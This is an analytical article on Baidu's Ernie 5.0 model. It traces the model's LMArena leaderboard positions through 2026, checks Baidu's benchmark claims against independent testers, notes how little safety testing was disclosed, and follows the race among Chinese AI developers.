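By November 22, 2026, ERNIE-5.0-0110 had fallen to 94th of 427 models, mostly because newer models had ranked above it. Comparing Ernie with models already on the leaderboard in January is a more useful way to judge its January result.

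| Model | In January 2026 | On November 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1st | 24th |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 4th | 47th |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3rd | 50th |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 2nd | 60th |
| Grok 4.1 | 5th | 69th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions | Below Ernie | 76th and 81st |
| GPT-5.1 (High) | Level with Ernie | 79th |
| ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1203 | Below ERNIE-5.0-0110 | 89th |
| ERNIE-5.0-0110 | 8th | 94th |
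| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below Ernie | 95th |
| GLM-4.7 | Below Ernie | 104th |
| GPT-5.2 (High) | Outside the top five | 108th |

At least 12 of the models available in January now rank above ERNIE-5.0-0110, so it would be 13th at best in that group. The models above it include both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had ranked below it, and two versions of the older Claude Opus 4.1.

This could have happened without Baidu changing the model. Scores around eighth place were so close that losing a few points would be enough, and the January interval allowed for a loss of nine. Early results that make news are also more likely to have been lucky, because a model that starts with an unlucky score attracts less attention. LMArena's May 2026 decision to count votes from ordinary chats may also have contributed, since LMArena expected some scores to shift slightly as it added such votes from earlier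 months.

Baidu's own versions also switched order, and the December preview now ranks five places above the official January version. The two are probably about equal, since neighboring models at this level tend to have nearly the same score, but the 9-point improvement reported in January has disappeared. LMArena's voters apparently did not prefer the official version to the preview from five weeks earlier.

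The improvement since October has held up better. Version 1022 was 20 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro in November 2025, and ERNIE-5.0-0110 is now just above it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as a fixed point, this suggests a gain of about 20 points instead of the original 28, enough for voters to choose the January version over the October one about 53% of the time. Nearly all of that gain must have come by the December preview.

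Baidu has also kept its lead over the other Chinese models of the time. ERNIE-5.0-0110 and the December preview both still rank above GLM-4.7, and further above Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview (114th), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo (123rd) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (131st).

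## Benchmark tests by Baidu and by others

Almost all the published benchmark scores for Ernie 5.0 come from Baidu's technical report of February 4, 2026. Baidu ran the tests with its own software, ERNIE-Eval. Baidu doesn't say which checkpoint it tested, so the scores may not be for ERNIE-5.0-0110, the version LMArena ranked. The scores are for the model as it was in early 2026, and many stronger models have appeared since.

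On these scores, Ernie 5.0 was very good at recalling facts and following instructions, but weaker than most of its rivals at difficult mathematics.

### Facts, instructions and tools

Baidu compared the finished model with four rivals on 21 text benchmarks. Ernie 5.0 had the highest score on six of them, each of which tests factual recall, instruction following or tool use. The table gives some of the results in these areas. Scores are percentages, and the DeepSeek model is the reasoning version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking.

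| Benchmark | What it asks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 (High) | Gemini 3 Pro | Ernie 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 28.02 | 54.00 | 51.30 | 69.33 | 74.01 |
| ChineseSimpleQA | Short factual questions in Chinese | 72.37 | 76.50 | 75.10 | 84.08 | 86.03 |
| MultiChallenge | Keeping to earlier instructions in a long conversation | 42.43 | 51.50 | 58.30 | 62.50 | 65.98 |
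| Multi-IF | Several instructions over several turns and languages | 71.17 | 76.10 | 70.00 | 81.15 | 85.56 |
| ACEBench, English | Choosing and using software tools | 81.40 | 80.90 | 79.30 | 80.90 | 87.70 |
| TAU2-Bench | Serving a simulated customer | 80.30 | 56.20 | 80.10 | 85.40 | 78.79 |
| SpreadSheetBench | Working with spreadsheets | 35.29 | 27.70 | 34.00 | 55.36 | 40.08 |

SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions, so Ernie's lead of 4.7 points over Gemini 3 Pro is too large to be due to chance. Baidu doesn't say whether the model could search the web during the test. If it could, the score would be much less impressive. But the model also did well on factual questions before post-training, when it could only continue text. It scored 65.24 on PopQA, another set of factual questions, compared with 51.74 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 at the same stage. A strong SimpleQA result is also plausible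 for such a large model.

Baidu's figures don't support its claim that post-training further improved the model's factual recall. The model scored 90.09 on ChineseSimpleQA before post-training and 86.03 afterward. The earlier test included ten sample questions with answers in each prompt, which may account for some of the difference. Baidu gives no earlier score for SimpleQA.

### Mathematics, science and coding

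Baidu also claims that Ernie 5.0 "consistently matches or outperforms" DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 (High) on most general reasoning, mathematics and coding benchmarks. Ten of Baidu's 21 text benchmarks are in these areas.

| Benchmark | What it asks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 (High) | Gemini 3 Pro | Ernie 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 85.00 | 86.20 | 87.10 | 86.88 | 83.80 |
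| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions written by experts | 25.10 | 21.60 | 24.80 | 37.50 | 25.81 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 82.40 | 86.40 | 85.70 | 91.90 | 86.36 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 93.10 | 88.00 | 94.60 | 95.00 | 89.06 |
| HMMT 2025 | Harder competition mathematics | 86.67 | 81.20 | 93.30 | 93.33 | 79.58 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competition programming | 81.06 | 72.90 | 81.70 | 86.34 | 76.21 |
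| HumanEval+ | Writing short programs | 90.80 | 94.50 | 92.70 | 95.12 | 94.48 |
| MBPP+ | Basic programming in Python | 81.48 | 73.80 | 83.10 | 86.21 | 82.54 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 97.60 | 92.90 | 98.80 | 95.50 | 96.50 |
| BBEH | Many kinds of difficult reasoning | 67.04 | 68.80 | 69.00 | 78.80 | 66.63 |

Ernie scored higher than DeepSeek's model on four of the ten tests, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on five and higher than GPT-5 on three. Two of its losses to Gemini 2.5 Pro were by 0.04 and 0.02 points. If differences of less than one point count as matches, Ernie matched or beat DeepSeek's model on five tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro on seven and GPT-5 on four. Baidu's claim is therefore true of Gemini 2.5 Pro but not of DeepSeek's model or GPT-5.

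The claim would be correct if it covered all 21 text benchmarks. Ernie beat DeepSeek's model on 13 of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 and GPT-5 on 12. Baidu seems to have applied a fair description of the whole comparison to the part where its model did worst.

Ernie came last of the five on MMLU-Pro, HMMT and BBEH. Baidu acknowledges a "moderate gap" between Ernie and models such as Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest reasoning tests. It doesn't mention that older models also beat Ernie on some of these tests.

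The mathematics scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. AIME and HMMT have 30 questions each, so one question is worth 3.3 points. Baidu evidently averaged many attempts. For example, 855 correct answers in 32 runs of AIME would give 89.06%. Averaging reduces the random variation in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from using so few questions. Ernie's one-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on AIME equals a third of a question and means very little. On HMMT, it trails Gemini 3 Pro by about four questions.

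The weakness in mathematics and coding probably comes from post-training. Baidu also compared the pre-trained versions of Ernie 5.0, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental model related to the DeepSeek model in the table. Ernie led on 19 of 22 tests and lost the other three to Kimi K2 by less than a point. It beat DeepSeek's model by 8.2 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 7.0 on LiveCodeBench. After post-training, Ernie trailed DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking by 4.9 points on LiveCodeBench and by 7.1 on HMMT, so DeepSeek's post-training apparently added more in these subjects than Baidu's did.

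Baidu's comparisons omit two important rivals, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Both were available before February 2026, and Baidu cites Claude Opus 4.5 in its introduction.

### Whether Baidu scored its rivals fairly

A company that tests its competitors' models could make them look worse, deliberately or by using settings that suit its own model. *OpenCompass* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese platform for testing AI models, provides a check on Baidu's scores for its rivals. Its published results include all four of Baidu's text rivals on six of the same benchmarks, but not Ernie 5.0.

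Across the 24 scores, the two sets of results typically differ by only about 1.5 points. Baidu's figures for its rivals are slightly higher on average, so there is no sign that it generally understated their scores.

Three of the differences between Baidu's and OpenCompass's scores would change whether a rival ranks above or below Ernie. On Humanity's Last Exam, Baidu gives GPT-5 24.80, just below Ernie's 25.81, but OpenCompass gives it 28.51. OpenCompass uses only the exam's text questions, and Baidu doesn't say whether it did the same. On LiveCodeBench, Baidu gives DeepSeek-V3.2 81.06, well above Ernie's 76.21, but OpenCompass gives it 75.43. On GPQA-Diamond, Baidu puts Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.04 points ahead of Ernie, but OpenCompass gives it 84.72, which is 1.64 points below Ernie's score.

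If OpenCompass's scores are used wherever they exist, Ernie would beat DeepSeek-V3.2 on five of the ten reasoning, mathematics and coding benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on six, and GPT-5 on only one, with a tie on GPQA-Diamond. Mixing scores from two testers isn't strictly fair, but the overall result hardly changes. Ernie was about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's model in these areas, and GPT-5 was better.

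In the OpenCompass results, the largest text model in the Ernie 4.5 family scored 32.60 on AIME 2025 and 41.05 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 89.06 and 76.21 for Ernie 5.0. Much of the improvement is probably due to reasoning, since the older model answered without first working through the problem at length.

### Understanding pictures and video

Baidu used 22 benchmarks to test how well Ernie 5.0 understands pictures and video. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on 19 of them. Ernie led on two, including DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, where it led by 0.01 points.

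Ernie's other first place, on VLMsAreBlind, was more convincing. The benchmark consists of visual tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the points where lines cross. Ernie scored 91.38, compared with 80.83 for Gemini 3 Pro. The encoder that picks up local detail may have helped, but Baidu published no score on this benchmark for the model without that encoder.

Ernie outperformed Qwen3-VL Thinking, Alibaba's reasoning model for text and images, on 16 of the 22 benchmarks. This supports Baidu's argument that a model trained on four modalities can perform as well as a more specialized one, although Ernie is also much larger than the Qwen3-VL versions whose weights Alibaba has published.

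The February figures for reading charts and documents are more mixed than Baidu's November claim, reported by VentureBeat, that Ernie beat GPT-5 (High) and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ernie beat GPT-5 on four of six such tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three. On ChartQA it scored 87.80, almost 10 points more than GPT-5. But on the reasoning questions in CharXiv, which uses charts from research papers, it scored 67.10 and GPT-5 scored 81.10. The ChartQA result is more relevant to customers who want to read values off ordinary business charts, and the CharXiv result to those analyzing scientific figures.

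Ernie was relatively weak on video, coming fourth of five models on all three video benchmarks, ahead of only Qwen3-VL. On Video-MME, which consists of questions about videos of widely varying lengths, it scored 81.35 with subtitles, compared with 88.40 for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the reason could be that Ernie uses only a quarter as many tokens for each video frame as for a still image.

### Making pictures and video, and handling sound

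For generation and sound, Baidu mostly compared Ernie 5.0 with specialized models. For error rates in the table, lower is better.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Ernie 5.0 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for | 90.1 | 91.0 (Qwen-Image) |
| VBench | Quality of a video and its match to the prompt | 84.20 | 85.06 (Veo 3) |
| AISHELL-1 | Errors in transcribing Chinese read aloud | 0.31% | 0.60% (Kimi-Audio) |
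| LibriSpeech, clean | Errors in transcribing English audiobooks | 1.16% | 1.22% (Qwen3-Omni) |
| WenetSpeech, meetings | Errors in transcribing Chinese meetings | 7.36% | 5.89% (Qwen3-Omni) |
| SD-QA | Spoken factual questions in many accents | 77.58 | 94.39 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| CochlScene | Recognizing a place from its sounds | 82.77 | 80.42 (Kimi-Audio) |
| Seed-TTS, Chinese | Wrong words in generated speech | 1.35% | 0.71% (CosyVoice 3) |
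| Seed-TTS, English | Wrong words in generated speech | 1.54% | 1.39% (Qwen3-Omni) |

The GenEval result is good for a general-purpose model. Ernie scored higher than Google's Nano Banana Pro (89.0) and OpenAI's GPT-Image (84.0). GenEval uses simple prompts, such as a request for two green cups, and checks whether the image matches. Baidu concludes from the score that Ernie makes "high-aesthetic images", but GenEval doesn't measure beauty.

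VBench combines two scores. Ernie had the best score for matching the prompt, 83.40, but Google's Veo 3 had better picture quality, with 85.70 to Ernie's 84.40. The overall figure gives quality four times as much weight:

(4 × 84.40 + 83.40) / 5 = 84.20

Veo 3 therefore won overall. Baidu had claimed in November that Ernie equaled or surpassed Veo 3 in both respects, according to VentureBeat. The detailed figures are less favorable to Ernie than the earlier slides, though the two comparisons may have used different tests.

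Ernie transcribed clear recordings very accurately. It was less accurate on meetings, where people interrupt each other and sit at different distances from the microphone, though post-training had cut its error rate on them from 22.85% to 7.36%.

Ernie did less well at voice conversation. During post-training, its score fell from 86.44 to 77.58 on SD-QA and from 4.39 to 3.74 out of 5 on CommonEval, which uses recorded questions from real speakers. The CommonEval score was the lowest of any model in the comparison. Ernie leads on written factual questions and could transcribe clear speech accurately, so the problem may lie in how post-training taught it to respond to speech. Baidu doesn't discuss the decline.

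Seed-TTS measures whether generated speech contains the right words. It doesn't measure how natural the voice sounds, and Baidu reports no listening test.

### What outside testers found

There is little outside evidence about Ernie 5.0, and most of it concerns the November preview. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, tested the preview on a range of text benchmarks. Its page, *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*, no longer shows the results, but other websites copied them. The figures below are from LLMBase's *baidu Models*, except the score for MMMU-Pro (a set of college-level questions with images), which is from Opper's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*.

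| Benchmark | Artificial Analysis, November preview | Baidu, February report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 83.80 | −0.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | 65 | 68.63 | −3.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 85.0 | 89.06 | −4.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 77.7 | 86.36 | −8.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.7 | 25.81 | −13.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 81.2 | 76.21 | +5.0 |

These results confirm that Ernie 5.0 was a capable model, but they leave doubt about Baidu's best figures in science. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, so a difference of 13 points cannot be due to chance. Baidu may have improved the model considerably between November and February. It may also have used settings that helped, such as more time to reason or access to tools. Baidu's scores for rivals on the same exam are within four points of the OpenCompass figures, so ERNIE-Eval doesn't seem to inflate everyone's results. An independent test of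 the January version would show which explanation is right.

The LiveCodeBench scores are the hardest to compare. The benchmark keeps adding new programming problems, and Baidu used those from August 2024 to May 2025. Artificial Analysis may have used a different selection.

Artificial Analysis also tested some skills that Baidu's report doesn't cover. On IFBench, which checks whether a model can follow unfamiliar kinds of instruction, the preview scored 41.4%, far below the 93.35 that Baidu reports on IFEval, an older test of the same kind. Baidu's lead in following instructions may therefore depend partly on familiar types of instruction.

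The preview scored only 6.7% on LCR, a test of reasoning over very long documents. The result is so far below the others that a technical fault, such as the service cutting off long inputs, could have caused it. Baidu published no score of its own for long documents, even though it trained the model to accept 128,000 tokens.

The preview scored 29.1 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*, dated March 26, 2026. That score was probably on version 4.0 of the index, an average of ten benchmarks. GPT-5.2 led that version with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The gap is much wider than LMArena's text leaderboard would suggest, although the low LCR result probably pulled Ernie's average down. Opper gives an index score of 14.3, apparently from another version, and scores from different versions can't be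 compared.

The current index, version 5.0, has no score for Ernie 5.0. The Japanese edition of the company's page, *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Previewの知能、性能、料金の分析*, gives the reason as "No publicly available API". The page covers only the preview, so Baidu may still have been selling access to other versions.

University researchers in China have also published comparisons, but the available ones do not include Ernie 5.0. *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts*, a University of Hong Kong study by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, tested 37 Chinese and American models, all released by September 2025.

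Baidu's results for generating images, video and speech are even harder to check. Artificial Analysis lists text as the preview's only output, so an outsider using the same service could not have repeated the GenEval, VBench or Seed-TTS tests.

### Why votes and tests disagree

LMArena's voters ranked ERNIE-5.0-0110 second in mathematics in January 2026, while in Baidu's own tests Ernie 5.0 came fourth of five models on AIME and last on HMMT.

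Part of the explanation might be that Ernie faced different rivals. Baidu did not include GPT-5.2 (High), the only model above Ernie in LMArena's mathematics category, in its tests. But Gemini 3 Pro was in both comparisons, so the difference in rivals can't explain everything. Gemini must have ranked below Ernie in LMArena's mathematics category, yet in Baidu's tests it beat Ernie by 5.9 points on AIME and 13.8 on HMMT.

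Chance is a more likely cause. Category scores are based on far fewer votes than overall scores, so Gemini 3 Pro could have ranked slightly below Ernie in mathematics even if voters generally preferred its answers. LMArena's archive of past rankings could show whether Ernie kept its place as more votes came in.

The questions also differ. HMMT problems are meant to be hard for talented students, whereas many visitors to LMArena probably want help with homework or a calculation. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro answers 98% of such questions correctly and Ernie answers 95%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both models are right about 93% of the time, and voters may then choose the answer with the clearer explanation. Ernie's strength in following instructions would help it in those cases, and its weakness on competition problems would rarely matter.

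Researchers could test this by giving both models a sample of LMArena's mathematics questions and having experts check the answers. LMArena's style control can't adjust for how clearly a proof is written, so to measure the effect of presentation, they could rewrite the answers in a uniform style and ask people to vote again. If Ernie's advantage disappeared, it would mean voters had been responding mainly to its explanations.

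Finally, Baidu and LMArena may have tested different checkpoints. Baidu had already made a separate text version of the November preview, so it could have done something similar in January. Only Baidu can easily settle this, by naming the version it tested for its report or publishing scores for ERNIE-5.0-0110.

The disagreement extends beyond mathematics. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 ranked below Ernie, the top Chinese model on LMArena in January, but it did better on fixed tests. It averaged 77.6 across the six benchmarks in *OpenCompass*, and Baidu's scores for Ernie on the same six average 75.8. That difference is small enough to come from how the two organizations ran the tests. GLM-4.7's leads of 6.4 points on AIME and 7.6 on LiveCodeBench are less likely to have that cause, since both are larger than any of the 24 differences between the two testers' scores for Ernie's rivals. A programmer choosing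 between the two models would have had good reason to try GLM-4.7 first.

### Safety tests

Baidu disclosed very little about safety testing. The only direct safety result in its report is from AdvBench, where the model refused 99.23% of harmful spoken requests.

AdvBench has 520 requests, so Ernie apparently failed to refuse four of them. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 98.46 corresponds to eight failures, and Kimi-Audio had none. All the models compared scored between 98 and 100, so the test barely distinguishes them. It also uses only plain requests for harmful help. People who want to misuse a model usually disguise their purpose, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. Baidu reports no test of such attempts, known as jailbreaks.

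A model could get a perfect score on AdvBench by refusing every request, including harmless ones, so a more thorough test also has to check for unnecessary refusals. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 safety questions to compare models for use in education. They included 250 requests that a model should refuse, 250 harmful ones that it should steer toward something constructive, and 250 that sound sensitive but deserve a normal answer. The remaining questions covered teaching situations and jailbreaks.

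Jiang and colleagues tested nine models, including some from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and ByteDance, but none from Baidu. The Chinese models did best on safety. Their advantage was greatest on topics sensitive specifically in China, but they also did better on content that is harmful anywhere. Among the nine, models with higher safety scores tended to be worse at practical teaching tasks. Ernie 5.0 may well follow the same pattern, but each company trains its models differently, so these results can't replace a test of Baidu's model.

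Nobody outside Baidu seems to have published a safety evaluation of Ernie 5.0. Baidu's report has no results on whether the model would help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and none on harmful pictures, video or speech. The model can generate speech in a chosen speaker's voice, so one obvious test is whether it refuses to imitate a real person without permission.

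## How long Ernie 5.0 led the Chinese models, and what Baidu did next

ERNIE-5.0-0110 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on LMArena's text leaderboard for about a month. Baidu won the position back in late April 2026 with Ernie 5.1, but had lost it by October. In November, Baidu published the weights of a smaller model, Ernie 5.5 Flash.

### The Chinese field in January 2026

Baidu's main competitors in China were three internet companies (Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent) and four younger AI companies (Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax).

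Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) makes the GLM models, and its GLM-4.7 ranked next among Chinese models after Ernie in January. The company went public in Hong Kong that month after raising about $558 million (S&P Global, 2026). Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026), an article about Zhipu's next model, dates the listing to January 8, gives a valuation of $7.1 billion and calls Zhipu the world's first publicly traded foundation model company. Baidu had been publicly traded for 20 years by then, so the claim holds only if "foundation model company" means one that does little else.

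On January 27, five days after Baidu's launch event, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which accepts text, images and video in a single prompt. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's backers but also competes with it through its Qwen models. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) described a "domestic arms race" ahead of an expected new model from DeepSeek. That model, DeepSeek V4, did not reach LMArena until April 23.

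MiniMax and Tencent were much further behind in text chat. Of the models on the text leaderboard in January, MiniMax's best ranks 195th and Tencent's best ranks 179th in LMArena's ranking of November 22, 2026, compared with 94th for ERNIE-5.0-0110. The models Tencent added in January went on the leaderboards for making videos and editing images.

ByteDance, whose Doubao was the most popular chatbot in China, seems to have been missing from the text ranking. LMArena's changelog lists no new ByteDance text model between mid-August 2025 and February 15, 2026. So when Ernie 5.0 ranked first among Chinese models in January, it had probably not been compared with ByteDance's current model.

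Most of these rivals published open weights. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists ten main open-weight releases from January 27 to February 17. Eight came from Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba, but none from Baidu. DeepSeek had already built its reputation on open models. ByteDance kept its new Seed models closed, as Baidu did with Ernie 5.0.

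Open weights made some of the alternatives attractive to businesses. Zhipu charged $1.00 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens for GLM-5, its February model, about the same as Baidu charged for Ernie 5.0. But customers could download GLM-5 under the permissive MIT license and run it themselves if they had at least eight Nvidia H200 processors or similar hardware.

### Why Baidu seemed to have fallen behind

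Ernie Bot had lost users to newer chatbots, and developers had turned to Qwen and DeepSeek. Baidu had also been slow to publish weights, which limited what outside developers could do with its models.

Ernie's absence from the top of earlier rankings reinforced this impression. MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in April 2026* (2026), the Japanese bank's summary of LMArena's text rankings, includes top tens from June 2024 and April 2025, and neither has an Ernie model. The only Chinese model in the June 2024 list is Yi Large, from the start-up 01.AI, and the April 2025 list includes DeepSeek V3.

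Baidu's eighth place in January was therefore a real change. Ernie was the only Chinese model in the top ten in MUFG's January 16 snapshot, and there were none in its snapshots for February, March and April.

### When another Chinese model passed it

Five rival models could have ended Ernie's lead. The dates in the table are when LMArena added them to its text leaderboard.

| Model | Company | Date of listing | Known position or score |
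|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.0-0110 | Baidu | January 14 | 8th on January 16, 28th on April 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot | January 27 | No higher than 1,452 when GLM-5 came out, 25th on April 8 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | February 11 | 11th with 1,452 at release, 23rd on April 8 |
| Seed 2.0 preview | ByteDance | February 15 | 6th on February 16, according to ByteDance |
| Qwen 3.5 Max preview | Alibaba | March 19 | 15th on April 8 |
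| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 23 | 1,458 in November |

ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) provides the earliest direct evidence that another Chinese model had passed Ernie 5.0. It says that Seed ranked sixth on the text leaderboard and third on the vision leaderboard as of February 16. Ernie had been eighth in the text ranking a month earlier, and two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 had since entered above it, so Seed was almost certainly ahead of Ernie.

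The vision half of the company's claim is correct. ByteDance was third in LMArena's vision ranking of February 15, 2026, with 1,267 points, which makes the text half believable too. However, the vision score came from only 1,491 votes, and its margin of ±16 was consistent with any rank from first to ninth. The text score was presumably just as uncertain. If the leading models still had their January scores, sixth place in the text ranking meant about 1,470 points, only 10 more than Ernie's January score. So Seed ranked above Ernie, but the votes may not show that people preferred it.

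Seed's high position also seems to have been brief. It is missing from MUFG's February top ten, which must be from after February 21 because it includes a version of GPT-5.2 that LMArena listed that day. Eight of those ten models were already on the leaderboard on February 16, when ByteDance put only five models above Seed, so the two newer models alone could not have pushed it out of the top ten. Either Seed's score fell as more votes came in or LMArena had stopped ranking the preview. The later Seed 2.0 Pro was listed on April 6 and ranked 18th on April 8.

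GLM-5 may have passed Ernie a few days before Seed did. Its 1,452 points were fewer than Ernie's 1,460 in January, but Ernie's score had probably dropped by February. Ten models ranked above GLM-5 at its release. The seven that had been above Ernie in January and the two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 would account for nine of them. The tenth could have been either Ernie or OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (High), which was nearly level with Ernie in January. GPT-5.1 (High) is at least as likely, since it was four places above Ernie by April.

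Kimi K2.5 is less likely to have been the first to overtake Ernie. GLM-5 was the top open model at that point, so Kimi K2.5 cannot have scored higher than it. But Kimi K2.5 was three places above Ernie by April, so it may have overtaken Ernie earlier. Qwen 3.5 Max and DeepSeek V4 arrived too late to have been first.

ERNIE-5.0-0110 therefore probably led the Chinese models for 28 days if GLM-5 ended its lead, or 32 days if Seed did. The December preview was probably already first among Chinese models when LMArena listed it on December 22. Counting that preview, Ernie 5.0 led for seven or eight weeks. LMArena's archive of past rankings should show the exact date the lead ended.

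### How Ernie fell to 28th by April

MUFG's April 8 snapshot is firmer evidence that Baidu had lost the lead, since it covers all the companies at once. Five Chinese models ranked above ERNIE-5.0-0110, with Zhipu's GLM-5.1 highest at 14th. The others were Qwen 3.5 Max, Seed 2.0 Pro, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5.

Of the 27 models above Ernie, 17 were new since the January ranking. The other ten had been available in January, when only seven models ranked above Ernie. GPT-5.1 (High) and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had since passed it. This suggests that Ernie's score had slipped within 12 weeks, as might be expected if its first few thousand votes had slightly favored it by chance.

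Moonshot's scores give a rough idea of how far Ernie 5.0 slipped. In LMArena's text ranking of June 10, Moonshot's second-best model, presumably Kimi K2.5, had 1,450 points. If that model's score was about the same in April, Ernie would have had 1,450 or less, at least 10 points below its January score. A 10-point drop is slightly more than the January score's margin of ±9.

Even so, Ernie 5.0 ranked above some well-known rivals in April. DeepSeek's V3.2 models were outside the top 40, and GLM-4.7, second among Chinese models in January, was 39th.

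### Leading in other ways

Ernie led the Chinese models in chat votes in January, but Chinese rivals were already ahead on fixed tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* (2026), published the day that model was released, ranked it behind only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kimi K2.5 did particularly well on GDPval-AA, which tests models on office work, such as preparing a presentation, using a web browser and a computer's command line. It scored 1,309, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which led LMArena's text ranking in January.

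Programming is harder to compare because Baidu did not take part in LMArena's main test of it, a leaderboard on which users judge working websites that the models build. LMArena's changelog shows GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 and several MiniMax and Qwen models joining that leaderboard, but no version of Ernie 5.0 or 5.1.

A model can rank very differently on LMArena's text and website-building leaderboards. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April, it ranked sixth in website building and 24th in text, according to LMArena's announcement. Someone who wants help with emails and someone who wants a working web page could therefore reasonably choose different Chinese models.

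LMArena also calculates a coding score from text conversations. On May 14, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 had 1,527 points for coding, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (High), at less than a third of the price. Kimi K2.6 had 1,519 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi, had 1,517. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking was 36 points ahead of GLM-5.1. In the overall ranking of April 8, Zhipu had been eight places below OpenAI's model.

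Doubao, rather than Ernie, had the most weekly users in the Chinese market in early December 2025, with 155 million, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile in Caixin Global's *ByteDance unveils Doubao 2.0 AI model to tackle complex tasks* (2026). Baidu's figure of 202 million users for Ernie Assistant that month can't be compared directly, because it counts monthly users, including people who tried the service once.

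Download charts change even faster. On February 14, two days before Seed's reported sixth place, the top two free iPhone apps in China were Ant Afu, an assistant from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, and Alibaba's own assistant. Doubao had fallen to third. Neither Baidu's month ahead of the other Chinese models on LMArena nor ByteDance's new model explains that order. Downloads also depend on advertising and promotions, and an app that most people already have will get fewer new downloads.

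### Ernie 5.1 takes the lead back

Baidu returned to first place among Chinese companies with Ernie 5.1, a smaller model extracted from Ernie 5.0. LMArena (2026) announced on April 29 that the Ernie 5.1 preview had entered the text ranking in 13th place. Three weeks earlier, ERNIE-5.0-0110 had ranked 28th.

Ernie 5.1 ranked ahead of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4, their developers' newest models, which LMArena had added on April 22 and April 23 respectively. It also ranked ahead of GLM-5.1, the leading Chinese model on April 8.

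LMArena listed Ernie 5.1's strongest categories as well:

| Category | Position on April 29 |
|---|---|
| Legal and government | 1st |
| Business, management and finance | 4th |
| Software and IT services | 7th |
| Mathematics | 9th |
| Overall | 13th |

First place in legal and government questions was notable for a Chinese model, since every American rival was in the same ranking. But the preview had just joined the leaderboard, so its exact category positions were uncertain. LMArena also chose these four categories because they were Ernie's best. The model ranked 13th overall, so it must have done worse in others.

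Ernie 5.1 entered the mathematics category in ninth place, despite a much better standing among Chinese models overall. ERNIE-5.0-0110 had been second in that category in January. New American models account for part of the drop, and Ernie 5.0's second place may have been too high because it was based on only 315 votes.

It is unclear how long Ernie 5.1's lead lasted; it could have ended within a day or continued for several months. Alibaba added previews of Qwen 3.6 Max on April 30 and Qwen 3.7 Max on May 14, and Zhipu added GLM-5.2 on June 16. Any of these might have passed Ernie 5.1. Moonshot probably did not pass it before July, since its best model was 31st on June 10, with 1,462 points. By October, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, had overtaken Ernie 5.1 and was the only Chinese model in the top 20.

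### Kimi K3 and the promise of a return

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Coutures, Drew and Holmes reported in *What the New Kimi K3 Model Really Means* that it had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any other open model. That made it larger than Ernie 5.0, whose 2.4 trillion parameters had attracted much attention in January. Anyone with enough hardware could download Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 went to the top of an LMArena leaderboard for front-end coding, which covers the part of a website or app that users see. It ranked ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and no Ernie model had done as well on LMArena's coding leaderboards. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that the model had "all but erased" the American lead in AI, which was a broad conclusion to draw from one kind of programming.

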